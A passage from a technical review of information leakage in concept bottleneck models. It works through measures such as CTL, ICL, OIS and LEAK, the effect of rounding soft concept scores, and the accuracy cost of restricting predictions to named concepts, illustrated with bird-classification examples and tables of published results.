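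Correlated concepts can also make existing leakage easier to use. In the yellow-belly example, a linear label predictor could get only 75% right, because it can apply only one threshold to a single score. Suppose we add a second concept, "yellow flanks", which is present exactly when the belly is yellow and scores 1 when present and 0 when absent. Subtracting 0.7 times the second score from the first gives 0.2 for class 1 and 0.1 for class 0, whatever the colour of the belly. A linear predictor can now get 100% right, although neither concept is related to the class.

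Parisini and colleagues note that inter-concept leakage can help a model correct its own errors, because the scores of other concepts may still contain information about a badly predicted one.

### Reading a concept from the wrong part of the picture

Correlations also let a model predict a concept without using the part of the bird that the concept describes. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this with saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel influences a score. In their examples, the maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg colour" missed the leg. This happened with independent training as well as joint training, so the class loss can't be the only cause. But they showed only a few examples and suspected that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

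Saralajew and colleagues could avoid saliency methods because their patch-based model computes each score from a known square of 33 by 33 pixels. They compared each square's location with the body parts marked in the CUB dataset. When they trained with majority-vote labels, the square was close to the correct part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often used the head to predict features of the body, wings and tail. All birds of a species share the same majority-vote labels, so a model that recognises the species from its head can infer the rest. When they trained with each picture's original labels, the square was close to the correct part for 59% of head concepts and 46% of body concepts.

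They also varied how much of the picture each score could depend on. A linear classifier identified 72% of the birds from the concept scores of a ResNet-50, which can use most or all of the picture. With patches 33, 17 and 9 pixels wide, this fell to 43%, 32% and 16%. Much of the species information in the ResNet-50's scores therefore seems to come from outside a small patch. But concept accuracy also fell, from 95.8% for the ResNet-50 to 76.2% for the smallest patches, so some of the decline must come from the models recognising the concepts less well.

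### What rounding removes and what it leaves

Rounding to hard scores removes the leakage in the examples of the yellow bellies and the two markings, because every rounded score there equals the true label. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines leakage as the information about the class that soft scores add to hard ones, so hard scores cannot leak under that definition.

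Under the broader definition used here, hard scores can still leak information through their errors. Suppose the model gives the third kind of bird in the first table, which has no yellow belly and belongs to class 1, a score of 0.6 instead of 0.2. The rounded scores are then 1, 1, 1 and 0, and concept accuracy drops to 75%. But predicting class 1 whenever the rounded score is 1 is now right 75% of the time, compared with 50% when using the true concept label. Independent training prevents the label predictor from learning this rule, because it trains on the true concept labels, but the information is still in the scores.

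Rounding does not make a concept meaningful either. Mahinpei and colleagues created random concepts for pictures of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7 by adding up the pixel values with random weights and checking whether the total was below a random threshold. They then predicted whether each digit was even:

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

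The hard concepts were useful probably because all the random weights were positive, so each total mostly measured the amount of ink. Many yes-or-no answers with different thresholds approximate a continuous measurement of that amount. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) cites this experiment as evidence that hard CBMs leak through irrelevant concepts. This isn't leakage by the definition used here, because the information is in the labels themselves, but a person still couldn't use such concepts to understand the model's answer.

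On real bird photographs, rounding the concept scores removed only a small part of the extra information. Saralajew and colleagues trained a joint CBM on each picture's original concept labels, then used a linear classifier to identify the species from the CBM's concept scores. The classifier was right 57.2% of the time with soft scores and 52.1% with hard (rounded) scores, while the best of several classifiers trained on the true concept labels reached 37.5%. Some of the remaining gap may not be leakage, because only one annotator labelled each picture, and a model that has learned from thousands of pictures may describe some birds more reliably than their own labels do.

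With majority-vote labels, which can identify a species even as zeros and ones, rounding made almost no difference, lowering accuracy from 69.0% to 68.5%.

Rounding also discards legitimate uncertainty. In another of Lockhart and colleagues' datasets, the concept was impossible to determine for points in class 0 and clear for points in class 1, so a score near 0.5 was good evidence for class 0. Rounding the soft scores reduced accuracy from 99.7% to 51.9%.

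## How is leakage measured?

We can see from a table of scores that the "yellow belly" score reveals the class when there are only four kinds of bird and one concept, but we need a numerical measure for 112 concepts and thousands of photographs. Most proposed measures compare how much information about the class the concept scores contain with how much the true concept labels contain, usually in bits.

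### Entropy and mutual information

The entropy of the class Y is our uncertainty about it before we look at anything:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Two equally common classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and 200 equally common species have log₂ 200, or about 7.6 bits. The conditional entropy H(Y | A) is the uncertainty that remains on average once we know A. The mutual information is the difference between the two:

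I(A; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

It is zero when A and Y are independent, and it equals H(Y) when A determines Y.

The four kinds of bird have different scores (0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1), so the score ĉ determines the class and I(ĉ; Y) is 1 bit. The true label c is unrelated to the class, so I(c; Y) is 0.

Mutual information depends on whether values differ, not on how much. If the scores were 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.01, they would still carry 1 bit of information about the class. A measure based on mutual information therefore gives an upper limit on how much information a label predictor could use, and a simple predictor may use much less.

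### Subtracting the information in the label

Parisini and colleagues define a concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for each concept i, which measures task leakage:

CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; Y)/H(Y) − I(cᵢ; Y)/H(Y))

Dividing by H(Y) keeps the score between 0 and 1. For the four kinds of bird, the excess is 1 − 0 = 1 bit and H(Y) is also 1 bit, so the CTL is 1. A negative difference counts as zero because it means the model has learned the concept poorly. A model's CTL is the average over its concepts.

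Their interconcept leakage score (ICL) does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ)))

In the earlier example, an animal belongs to class 1 when it has exactly one of two markings. Each score takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits, and each score determines the other. The first term is therefore 2/√(2 × 2) = 1. The true markings are independent, so the second term is 0 and the ICL is 1. The CTL is also 1, because either score alone determines the class and neither true marking alone does.

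The ICL compares one concept's score with another concept's score, rather than with that concept's label. If both scores rise slightly with the photograph's brightness, the ICL goes up even though neither score adds information about the other's concept. The ICL also goes up if both scores leak the class, so it overlaps with the measure of class leakage.

Concept scores are continuous in practice, and Parisini and colleagues estimate entropy and mutual information from the distances between neighbouring data points. The ICL's upper limit of 1 holds only if a variable's mutual information with itself equals its entropy, which is true only for discrete variables. For a continuous score, this mutual information is infinite, so the size of an ICL value depends on how the estimator handles it.

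Averaging over concepts can also hide a serious leak. If one of 112 bird concepts encoded the species completely and the others leaked nothing, the model's CTL would be below 0.01. Parisini and colleagues therefore also look at the scores of individual concepts.

Leakage that appears only when scores are combined is harder to detect. Suppose two concepts are irrelevant to the class, but each score also encodes a different hidden feature of a bird's picture. The bird belongs to class 1 when the picture has exactly one of the two features. If the features are independent and equally likely to be present or absent, neither score alone is informative about the class, and the two scores are unrelated. CTL and ICL are then both zero, although a non-linear label predictor can determine the class from the two scores together.

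Parisini and colleagues say that one model leaks more than another if its CTL and ICL are both clearly higher, or if one score is clearly higher and the other is about the same. This rule can't rank the models if one score is clearly higher and the other clearly lower.

### Do the scores predict what interventions do?

Parisini and colleagues tested their measures against an intervention score:

S = a − a*

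Here a* is the accuracy of the model's own label predictor when it receives every concept's true label, and a is the accuracy of a label predictor trained on those concept labels from the start. If S is large, the model's label predictor relies on something that the true concept labels lack.

The researchers first looked for pairs of models with nearly the same accuracy. The TabularToy dataset consists of tables of numbers, while the dSprites and 3dshapes datasets contain computer-drawn objects.

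| Dataset | Model | Concept accuracy | Class accuracy | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0.000 |
| TabularToy | logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 0.301 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0.000 |
| dSprites | logits, λ = 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 0.139 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0.000 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 0.674 |

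Both 3dshapes models predict every concept and every class correctly, but when the second model is given the true concept values, its accuracy is 67 percentage points below the maximum those values allow. In all three pairs, the model with the larger S was also the leakier one according to both CTL and ICL.

They then trained many models with different λ and correlated each measure with S. They also included an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), for comparison. OIS trains a small network for every ordered pair of concepts (12,432 networks for 112 concepts) to predict one concept's label from the other's score, then compares the results with those for true labels.

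| Measure | Correlation with S, eight datasets | Birds (CUB) | Skin lesions (HAM10K) | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTL | 0.49 to 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 8 of 8 |
| ICL | 0.41 to 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 5 of 8 |
| OIS | −0.06 to 0.82 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 3 of 8 |

Of Parisini and colleagues' two measures, the CTL did better than the OIS on every dataset. The ICL did slightly worse than the OIS on three, although they write that both measures did better on all of them. The OIS also varied a lot when they recomputed it for the same model, and it was well above zero for hard CBMs, where the CTL and ICL were close to zero.

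A correlation of 0.49 on skin lesions means the CTL accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in S. Some of the higher correlations may arise because a low λ both increases leakage and worsens interventions. S is also an imperfect measure of leakage because, as Parisini and colleagues point out, a model can respond well to interventions and still leak. For models that use logits, S may depend on which logit is used to represent "present", as in the bird interventions of Koh and colleagues.

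### Conditioning on the label

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* measures leakage as the information that the score adds for someone who already knows the label:

I(Y; ĉ | c) = H(Y | c) − H(Y | ĉ, c)

For the four kinds of bird, this is 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the same as the excess before normalisation. In general the two measures differ:

I(Y; ĉ | c) = [I(ĉ; Y) − I(c; Y)] + I(Y; c | ĉ)

The last term is the information the label adds once the score is known. It is zero when the score determines the label, as it does for these birds, but it can be positive when the concept predictor makes mistakes. In the earlier variant, the model wrongly detected a yellow belly on the third kind of bird, so the rounded scores were 1, 1, 1 and 0. The excess in that case is 0.31 bits, but the conditional information is 0.5 bits.

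The CTL can be zero even when the score tracks the wrong concept. Suppose there are four equally common species, one for each combination of yellow belly and crest, and the "yellow belly" score actually tracks the crest. The score and the label each give 1 bit of information about the species, so the CTL is zero. The conditional information is 1 bit, because someone who knows the belly label still learns about the crest from the score. Measuring concept accuracy would reveal the problem, since the model's belly predictions are right only half the time. Reports of the CTL should therefore always include a measure of concept accuracy.

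The tree-based method estimates the conditional information in steps:

1. Train a decision tree on the true concept labels until no useful split remains.
2. In each leaf, allow further splits on the soft scores of the concepts that the tree used to get there.
3. Count the drop in entropy from such a split as leakage.

If the pictures s in a leaf split into s₁ and s₂, the drop is

H(Yₛ) − (|s₁|/|s|) H(Yₛ₁) − (|s₂|/|s|) H(Yₛ₂)

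where |s| is the number of pictures in s.

One test used the handwritten digits 6, 8 and 9, with concepts for length, thickness and width, and a decision tree with 15 leaves. With a sequentially trained concept predictor, soft scores allowed further splits in three leaves. The largest information gain was 0.230 bits, from the score for "large length", and that split raised accuracy in its leaf from 44.9% to 57.7%. With a jointly trained predictor, soft scores split six leaves. In the same leaf as before, the gain was 0.968 bits and accuracy reached 80.7%.

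Unlike a single number for the whole model, this method shows which decisions leakage affects. But it uses only the soft scores of concepts already in the tree. A tree that splits only when the split helps would never use "yellow belly" in the four-bird example, so the method would find no leakage there. Also, because a tree picks the split with the largest gain, a small gain may be partly due to chance.

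### Estimating the information with two classifiers

Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the same conditional information for all the concepts together. They train one classifier to predict the class from the true labels c, and another to predict it from c and the scores ĉ. The average logarithmic loss of each classifier on test data estimates one of the two entropies:

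I(Y; ĉ | c) ≈ loss(c) − loss(c, ĉ)

The second classifier receives all the scores at once, so this test can detect leakage through combinations of scores. Even a linear classifier would be enough in the four-bird example, because the label lets it correct for the colour of the belly, as the "yellow flanks" score did earlier.

A classifier's expected loss cannot be lower than the true conditional entropy, so both terms tend to be too high. A poor first classifier makes the leakage estimate too high, while a poor second classifier makes it too low and can even make it negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. The second classifier has more inputs, so with little data it will often be the worse of the two.

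Makonnen and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts and five classes. Some features determined the concept labels. The others influenced the class and the concept scores but not the labels, so they were the source of the leakage. When more features determined the labels, fewer were left to leak, so the estimate should have fallen.

It fell most consistently with XGBoost, which builds many small decision trees one after another. A small neural network worked reasonably well when there was little noise. A random forest, which averages many independently grown trees, often gave negative values that barely changed with the amount of leakage. A poorly chosen classifier can therefore make a leaky model appear clean.

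These experiments check whether the estimate moves in the right direction, not whether its value in bits is correct. The scores were also artificial, except in a preliminary run with a jointly trained CBM, where leakage fell as λ increased. Makonnen and colleagues suggest dividing the estimate by I(Y; x | c), the information that the whole input x gives about the labels once c is known. That would give the share of this information that leaked, but it requires a third classifier.

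### Counting what a linear classifier can use

Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026), in *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2025, measure leakage through classification performance. They sort the k concepts by how strongly their true labels correlate with the class, weakest first. For each ℓ from 1 to k, they train two linear classifiers on the first ℓ concepts, one with the model's scores and one with the true labels. They compare the two by F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier:

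gapₗ = F1(first ℓ scores) − F1(first ℓ labels)

LEAK = Σ max(gapₗ, 0) / (kZ)

Z is 1 minus the average F1 of the classifiers trained on true labels, so LEAK is at most 1. The order of the concepts matters because the first few should contain little information about the class. If their scores predict the class well, the scores must contain information from something other than those concepts.

LEAK measures only the information that a linear classifier can use. In the four-bird example, a linear classifier can classify at most 75% of the birds correctly from the score and 50% from the label. With accuracy in place of F1, LEAK would be (0.75 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.5, even though the score determines the class. LEAK may still be the more relevant measure for CBMs with a linear label predictor.

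Debole and colleagues used LEAK to compare a CBM trained on human concept labels with four models that get their concepts from vision-language models. "Naïve", their own baseline, uses LLaVA's answers about whether each concept is present. LaBo and the label-free CBM use CLIP's scores, and VLG-CBM, by Srivastava and colleagues, uses labels from Grounding DINO. All five used the datasets' own concept lists. The tasks were to detect a red pill-shaped object in drawn scenes (Shapes3d), to predict the recorded gender of celebrities from 39 attributes such as "wearing lipstick" (CelebA), and to identify bird species (CUB).

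| Model | Shapes3d F1 | Shapes3d LEAK | CelebA F1 | CelebA LEAK | CUB F1 | CUB LEAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBM, human labels | 0.99 | 0.18 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.69 | 0.10 |
| Naïve | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.02 |
| LaBo | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.01 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.01 |
| VLG-CBM | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.02 |

VLG-CBM leaks least of all on Shapes3d and almost as much as possible on CelebA. Its leakage is low on Shapes3d because its scores contain little information about the class (its F1 is 0.52), and Debole and colleagues warn that LEAK tends to be low for any model that classifies poorly. On CelebA, the scores of the least relevant attributes alone were enough to predict gender well. Grounding DINO's labels there were poor, with an average precision of 56% and recall of 54%, compared with 97% and 90%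 on the birds. But across all the models, Debole and colleagues found no direct relation between label quality and leakage.

The naïve model's 0.99 may have a simpler cause. The LLaVA prompt seems to have included the name of the picture's class, which could have put the class directly into the concept labels.

The low values on CUB are weak evidence against leakage. LEAK counts only cases where a model's scores predict the species better than the true concept labels do, and on CUB the true labels already suffice to identify the species, so the scores can hardly do better. Among the CUB models, the rank correlation between LEAK and F1 was 0.97, so LEAK mostly tracked how well each model classified. The label-free CBM identified species about as well as the CBM with human labels, but its average concept AUC was 0.25, while the other model's was 0.91. (An AUC of 0.5 normally means chance, so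 the absolute values are hard to interpret.) The label-free CBM's scores must contain a lot of information about the species that doesn't come from the named concepts. Its LEAK was still only 0.01, for the same reason that the CTL was zero for the "yellow belly" score that tracked the crest.

Across all 75 trained models, the OIS correlated strongly with concept AUC but not with LEAK, so a model with a good OIS can still leak class information.

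### Replacing scores with their own rounded values

In *Measuring What Matters*, Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) describe a test that needs no true concept labels. They generated pictures of fictional robots whose body parts determine their type by a known rule. When they trained a CBM on concept labels from CLIP, it classified 71.9% of the robots correctly. Its accuracy fell to 53.6% when they gave it the true values of all the concepts.

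Accuracy may have dropped because the scores measure something other than the named concepts, or because the label predictor depends on small differences between scores. To find out, Skirzyński and colleagues rounded each of the model's scores to 0 or 1. This changed none of the predicted concepts, but accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the model had relied on information that rounding removes. The same happened with concepts chosen by a language model and with single words ranked by CLIP. For models trained on the concepts in the true rule, replacing the scores with correct values helped more than rounding them.

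Rounding also removes legitimate uncertainty, as Lockhart and colleagues' data showed, so a drop in accuracy does not prove leakage. If accuracy stays the same, the model may still leak information through errors in its rounded scores.

### When the prediction does not depend on the measured scores

All these measures assume that the class prediction depends only on the scores that go into the formula. Some newer models break this assumption. The energy-based ECBM, one of the architectures that Skirzyński and colleagues tested, uses a single encoding of the image both to detect the concepts and, until someone intervenes, to predict the class. Because class information can bypass the concept scores in such a model, their CTL could be almost zero whether or not the named concepts explain the prediction.

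Concept embedding models represent each concept by a vector as well as a probability. Parisini and colleagues found that stronger concept supervision lowered the CTL and ICL of the probabilities but increased the information the vectors contained about other concepts. The label predictor uses the vectors, so the improvement in the probabilities was misleading.

They could not compute CTL directly for the vectors, because the error in a mutual information estimate depends on the number of dimensions. Subtracting an estimate for a single label from one for a long vector would mix two different errors. Instead, they averaged I(vector; Y)/H(Y) over the concepts and compared this average across models. Models with higher averages classified more accurately, whereas concept accuracy was unrelated to class accuracy. Because no baseline is subtracted, the average also includes the information about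 the class that the concepts legitimately carry.

### Why the true labels matter

A low leakage score is therefore good evidence of low leakage only if the model classifies well, predicts its concepts accurately and bases its answer only on the measured scores. Even then, the score depends on the list of concepts and their labels. Debole and colleagues gave every model the 112 CUB attributes, but the original versions of the label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and LaBo used 370, 723 and at least 2,000 concepts on this dataset. Nobody has true labels for those lists, so the values in the table may not apply to the models people use.

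Mistakes in the concept labels can look like leakage. Suppose a yellow belly determines which of two equally common classes a bird belongs to, and a model recognises yellow bellies perfectly. If annotators mislabel the belly colour of 10% of the birds at random, their labels carry only 0.53 bits about the class, while the model's scores carry 1 bit. The CTL is then 0.47, even though the model uses only belly colour.

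Majority-vote labels have the opposite effect on the conditional measure. If no two species share a list of these labels, the list identifies the species, so H(Y | c) is zero. The conditional information I(Y; ĉ | c) is then zero for any model, however much its scores differ from the named concepts. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control* reports that leakage on CUB fell as the concept list became more complete, but with such labels the measured leakage had to approach zero. The CTL of a single concept can still detect leakage, because one yes-or-no label carries at most 1 of the 7.6 bits needed to identify a species, and a soft score can carry more.

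## How much accuracy is lost when predictions may use only named concepts?

Papers on CBMs report accuracy far more often than leakage, usually next to the accuracy of a reference classifier that may use every feature. The difference between the two, the accuracy gap, can have three sources:

- Omission: the concept list leaves out something the task needs.
- Concept prediction: the list is sufficient, but the model can't tell from the picture which concepts are present.
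- The rule: the label predictor must be linear, or may use only a few concepts for each class.

With true concept labels we can measure the three separately. Let R be the accuracy of the reference classifier and M that of the CBM. Let T be the best accuracy that any rule can reach from the true labels, and T′ the best that a rule of the permitted kind can reach. Then

R − M = (R − T) + (T − T′) + (T′ − M)

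The brackets give the losses from omission, from the rule and from concept prediction, in that order. The loss from the rule can't be negative, but the others can. The loss from omission, R − T, is negative when annotators get more information from the pictures than the reference classifier does. The loss from concept prediction, T′ − M, can be negative when information leaks through the concept scores.

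### Human attributes

In 2020, Koh and colleagues compared their CBMs with a standard Inception-v3 network on the CUB bird pictures. The standard network misclassified 17.5% of the pictures. The CBMs misclassified 24.0% with independent training, 24.3% with sequential training and 19.9% with joint training.

The independent model's gap of 6.5 points comes from errors in predicting the attributes, not from a shortage of them. With majority-vote labels, a linear rule can identify every species by counting how many attributes match its list, as long as no two species have the same list. T and T′ are then both 100%. The loss from omission is 82.5 − 100 = −17.5 points, the loss from the rule is zero, and the loss from concept prediction is 100 − 76.0 = 24.0 points. The model got 3.4% of the 112 attributes wrong, which is nearly four mistakes per bird.

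Joint training closed most of the gap, but some of that improvement may come from leakage. On the bird dataset, Koh and colleagues used λ = 0.01, which puts little weight on the concept labels. The joint model's concept error, 3.1%, was slightly lower than the other models', but low concept error doesn't rule out leakage.

On the knee x-rays, using only named concepts lost no accuracy. The standard network's root mean square error was 0.441, slightly higher than that of any of the three CBMs. Margeloiu and colleagues found that a predictor given the true concept labels does far better, which means that much of the CBM's error comes from predicting the concepts incorrectly from the x-rays. But the standard network has to predict from the same x-rays and does no better.

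The standard network may also be too weak a reference, since it never sees the concept labels. Koh and colleagues trained another network, without a bottleneck, to predict both the species and the attributes, and its error on the birds was 16.2%. The joint CBM loses 3.7 points compared with this network, rather than the 2.4 it loses compared with the standard one.

### Long lists of soft scores

By 2023, researchers had replaced human labels with concept lists written by language models and concept scores from CLIP. In *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) reran two of these methods, LaBo and the label-free CBM, on CLIP ResNet-50 features. They compared both with a linear probe on 11 datasets that included aircraft, flowers, skin tumours and satellite pictures.

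LaBo was less accurate than the probe on every dataset, by only 0.5 to 2.7 points. The label-free CBM lost about four points on average, with the largest losses on birds (8.8) and skin tumours (9.6). LaBo used 7,900 concepts on average and the label-free CBM used 718, while this version of CLIP has 1,024 features. A list as long as LaBo's can easily span the whole feature space, as that many random directions would, so LaBo's small loss of accuracy is weak evidence that the descriptions are sufficient.

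Zhao and colleagues' own method, PS-CBM, beat the linear probe on all 11 datasets, for example by 74.0% to 72.6% on ImageNet and 70.1% to 67.4% on CUB. This is odd for a bottleneck. If PS-CBM's concept layer is linear, as in VLG-CBM, the probe can compute everything that PS-CBM can, so PS-CBM's lead must come from how it was trained.

One likely reason is that the labels teach the concept layer about the classes as well as the concepts. GPT-4o lists concepts for each class, and a picture is labelled with a concept only if the concept is on its class's list and has a CLIP score above 0.20. A picture of an aeroplane therefore never gets the label "beak", however high its CLIP score for "beak". Zhao and colleagues also varied how many concepts may belong to one class alone. Accuracy rose sharply when they allowed one such concept per class instead of none, and levelled off after two. A detector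 for a concept that only one class can have is nearly a detector for that class. The labels also came from a different version of CLIP, ViT-B/16, which may have added information that the probe lacked.

To reward short lists, Zhao and colleagues propose concept-efficient accuracy:

CEA = accuracy / (log_k m)^β

Here m is the number of concepts, β is 0.25, and k is the smallest number of yes-or-no answers that can tell the classes apart, which is 8 for 200 species. With 512 concepts, log₈ 512 is 3, and an accuracy of 70.1% gives a CEA of 53.3%. With 4,096 concepts and the same accuracy, the CEA would be 49.6%, so CEA penalizes a long list only mildly. CEA also doesn't account for how many concepts each class uses, and k counts yes-or-no answers, although a soft score can carry more information than one such answer.

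### Twenty thousand common words

*CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* (Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis, 2025) turns existing classifiers into CBMs with very little loss of accuracy, and its formula shows why such small losses are easy to get. The method first trains a small network to map a classifier's features into the vector space of a text encoder. The network is trained so that the match between a picture's new vector f and the vectors of the class names reproduces the classifier's original class probabilities. This step uses no concept labels.

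The concepts are the 20,000 most common English words, without the class names, their synonyms and closely related terms. If C is the matrix of word vectors and U the matrix of class-name vectors, the concept scores are f Cᵀ. The weight of a word for a class is the similarity of their text vectors, so the label predictor is C Uᵀ and needs no training. The class scores are therefore

f Cᵀ C Uᵀ

Without the concepts, the class scores would be f Uᵀ. The concepts affect the scores only through CᵀC, a 384 × 384 matrix. If this matrix were a positive multiple of the identity, the CBM would give exactly the same answers as the classifier without the bottleneck. Twenty thousand random vectors of equal length would nearly meet this condition, because they would cover all 384 dimensions about evenly.

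For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, accuracy fell from 76.1% with the original classifier to 75.8% after the mapping and 73.9% with the words. For BeiT-L/16, a larger vision transformer, it fell from 87.3% to 86.2%. With one vision transformer, the common words reached 79.3%, while concepts that a language model had written for the task reached 76.4%. We would expect the reverse if the accuracy gap measured how well the concepts describe the classes.

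Some of the associations are wrong. For "drake", a male duck, the top words included "Rihanna" and "lyric", because the text encoder associates the word more strongly with the musician than with the bird. Sammani and colleagues reply that such mistakes account for only about 0.01% of the class score. But with 20,000 words, the average word contributes 0.005%, so a correct word may not contribute much more.

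### Does a teacher close the gap?

Tapli and colleagues found larger gaps with their non-linear concept encoder. With ResNet-50 features, SAIL's scores and no distillation, their CBM was 9.0 points less accurate than the linear probe on ImageNet100 and 13.7 points less accurate on the scene dataset Places365 (33.64% against 47.33%).

When they add distillation, with the linear probe as the teacher, the label predictor minimises the usual class error and weight penalties plus

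βT² · KL(p_T, q_T)

where p_T and q_T are the class probabilities of the teacher and the CBM, and KL measures how far apart they are. Both sets of logits are first divided by a temperature T, which makes the less likely classes more visible. If the teacher's logits for "husky" and "wolf" are 4 and 0, the probability of "wolf" is 1.8% at T = 1 and 11.9% at T = 2. The CBM thus learns which wrong answers the probe finds plausible, as well as the right one.

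The teacher raised accuracy to 85.47% on ImageNet100, closing about a third of the gap, and to 35.44% on Places365, closing about an eighth.

The teacher affects only the label predictor, so the extra accuracy comes from information already in the concept scores. But some of that information may be leaked, and training the predictor to imitate a probe with access to every feature encourages it to use leaked information.

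We could check this by adding the teacher to a model whose concepts are random strings. If accuracy rose as much as with real concepts, the improvement would have little to do with their meaning. The earlier test with random strings, where accuracy fell by about 25 points, used the distilled model. It shows that the choice of concepts still matters with a teacher, but we can't tell how much of the 3.2-point improvement depends on meaning without the same test on an undistilled model.

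The gap almost disappears with other networks. With features from Perception Encoder, a vision network from 2025, and scores from SigLIP, another vision-language model, the distilled CBM reached 96.14% on ImageNet100 and the linear probe 96.56%. Tapli and colleagues conclude that the choice of vision network matters more than the choice of vision-language model. That is true of accuracy, but their results give a different picture of the gap (in percentage points):

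| Vision network | Probe accuracy | Gap with CLIP | Gap with SAIL | Gap with FLAIR | Gap with SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 91.30% | 2.14 | 5.74 | 4.30 | 1.18 |
| DINOv2 | 92.72% | 0.50 | 3.44 | 3.04 | 0.98 |
| Franca | 94.10% | 0.44 | 5.70 | 4.02 | 0.42 |
| Perception Encoder | 96.56% | 0.72 | 3.00 | 2.72 | 0.42 |

Replacing SAIL with SigLIP shrinks the accuracy gap between the probe and the CBM on ResNet-50 features by 4.6 points. Keeping SigLIP and replacing the ResNet-50 with Perception Encoder shrinks the gap by only 0.8 points. This may overstate the effect of the stronger network, since both make fewer errors with it. With SigLIP, the CBM makes 14% more errors than the probe on ResNet-50 features and 12% more on Perception Encoder features.

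### Five concepts per class

In all these models, a class may draw on hundreds or thousands of concepts. Srivastava and colleagues limit this with the number of effective concepts (NEC), the average number of concepts that have a non-zero weight for a class. For C classes, k concepts and weights W, it is

NEC = (1/C) Σᵢ Σⱼ 1[Wᵢⱼ ≠ 0]

where i runs over the classes, j runs over the concepts, and the bracket counts 1 for every non-zero weight. If three classes use four, five and six concepts, the NEC is 5. They recommend comparing models at NEC = 5, because a person can easily check five concepts. To reach that value, they start with a weight penalty so strong that hardly any weight survives, relax it step by step until the NEC is close to 5, and then remove the smallest weights that are left over.

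Listing the five most important concepts of an unrestricted model doesn't fully explain its predictions, because the other concepts also affect them. When Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each bird species, 49% of the label-free CBM's predictions changed, as did 81% of LaBo's. Only 0.12% changed for their own VLG-CBM, which they had trained to use an average of five concepts per species (NEC = 5).

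The table gives their results on CLIP ResNet-50 features. The first number is the accuracy at NEC = 5, and the number in brackets is the average accuracy at NEC = 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. LM4CV is the method of Yan and colleagues, who compared GPT-3's attributes with random phrases. The linear probe is from Zhao and colleagues, who used the same version of CLIP but may have prepared the data differently.

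| Concepts | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 67.6% (77.5%) | 29.5% (47.2%) | 18.0% (39.6%) | 25.4% (40.1%) |
| LM4CV | 53.7% (69.0%) | 14.6% (36.7%) | 3.8% (26.7%) | 3.6% (15.3%) |
| LaBo | 78.7% (82.1%) | 44.8% (55.2%) | 24.3% (45.5%) | 42.0% (59.3%) |
| Label-free CBM | 84.1% (85.4%) | 56.5% (62.2%) | 52.9% (62.2%) | 31.4% (52.7%) |
| VLG-CBM | 88.6% (88.6%) | 65.7% (66.5%) | 59.7% (62.7%) | 60.4% (66.0%) |
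| Linear probe | 88.5% | 69.8% | 72.6% | 67.4% |

LM4CV does worse than random directions because its label predictor connects every class to every concept, not because of the quality of its concepts. An NEC of 5 therefore leaves it with five concepts in total to distinguish ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The random model could use a different five of its 4,096 directions for each class.

The limit also explains most of LaBo's loss. Without it, LaBo reached 66.8% on CUB and 72.1% on ImageNet in Zhao and colleagues' experiments, within a point of the probe. At NEC = 5, it reached 42.0% and 24.3%. Different groups trained the limited and unlimited models, but that is unlikely to account for differences of 25 and 48 points. The limit could have removed either useful description or leaked information, and accuracy alone doesn't show which.

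Limiting the number of concepts a model may use can lower its accuracy even when the full set of concepts is sufficient and the model recognises each one perfectly. Suppose a disease is present exactly when at least five of nine signs are, and each sign is present half the time, independently of the others. A linear rule that counts all nine signs is always right. The best rule that uses only five signs predicts the disease when at least three of them are present. It is right in 201 of 256 cases, or 78.5%, so the limit alone lowers accuracy by 21.5 percentage points.

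Even with this limit, named concepts don't beat random directions on every network. On the ResNet-18 already trained on CUB, the label-free CBM reached 53.5% at NEC = 5, compared with 68.9% for random directions. NEC limits how many concepts a class uses, but not how many it can choose from. The random model had 512 directions available, more than the label-free CBM had concepts.

### Concept labels that reveal the class

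According to *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026), VLG-CBM's good results at NEC = 5 also need an explanation other than good concepts. VLG-CBM assigns each concept to certain classes, uses Grounding DINO to look for it only in pictures of those classes, and labels every other picture as not showing it. Learning a concept that is marked present in only one class is nearly the same as learning the class.

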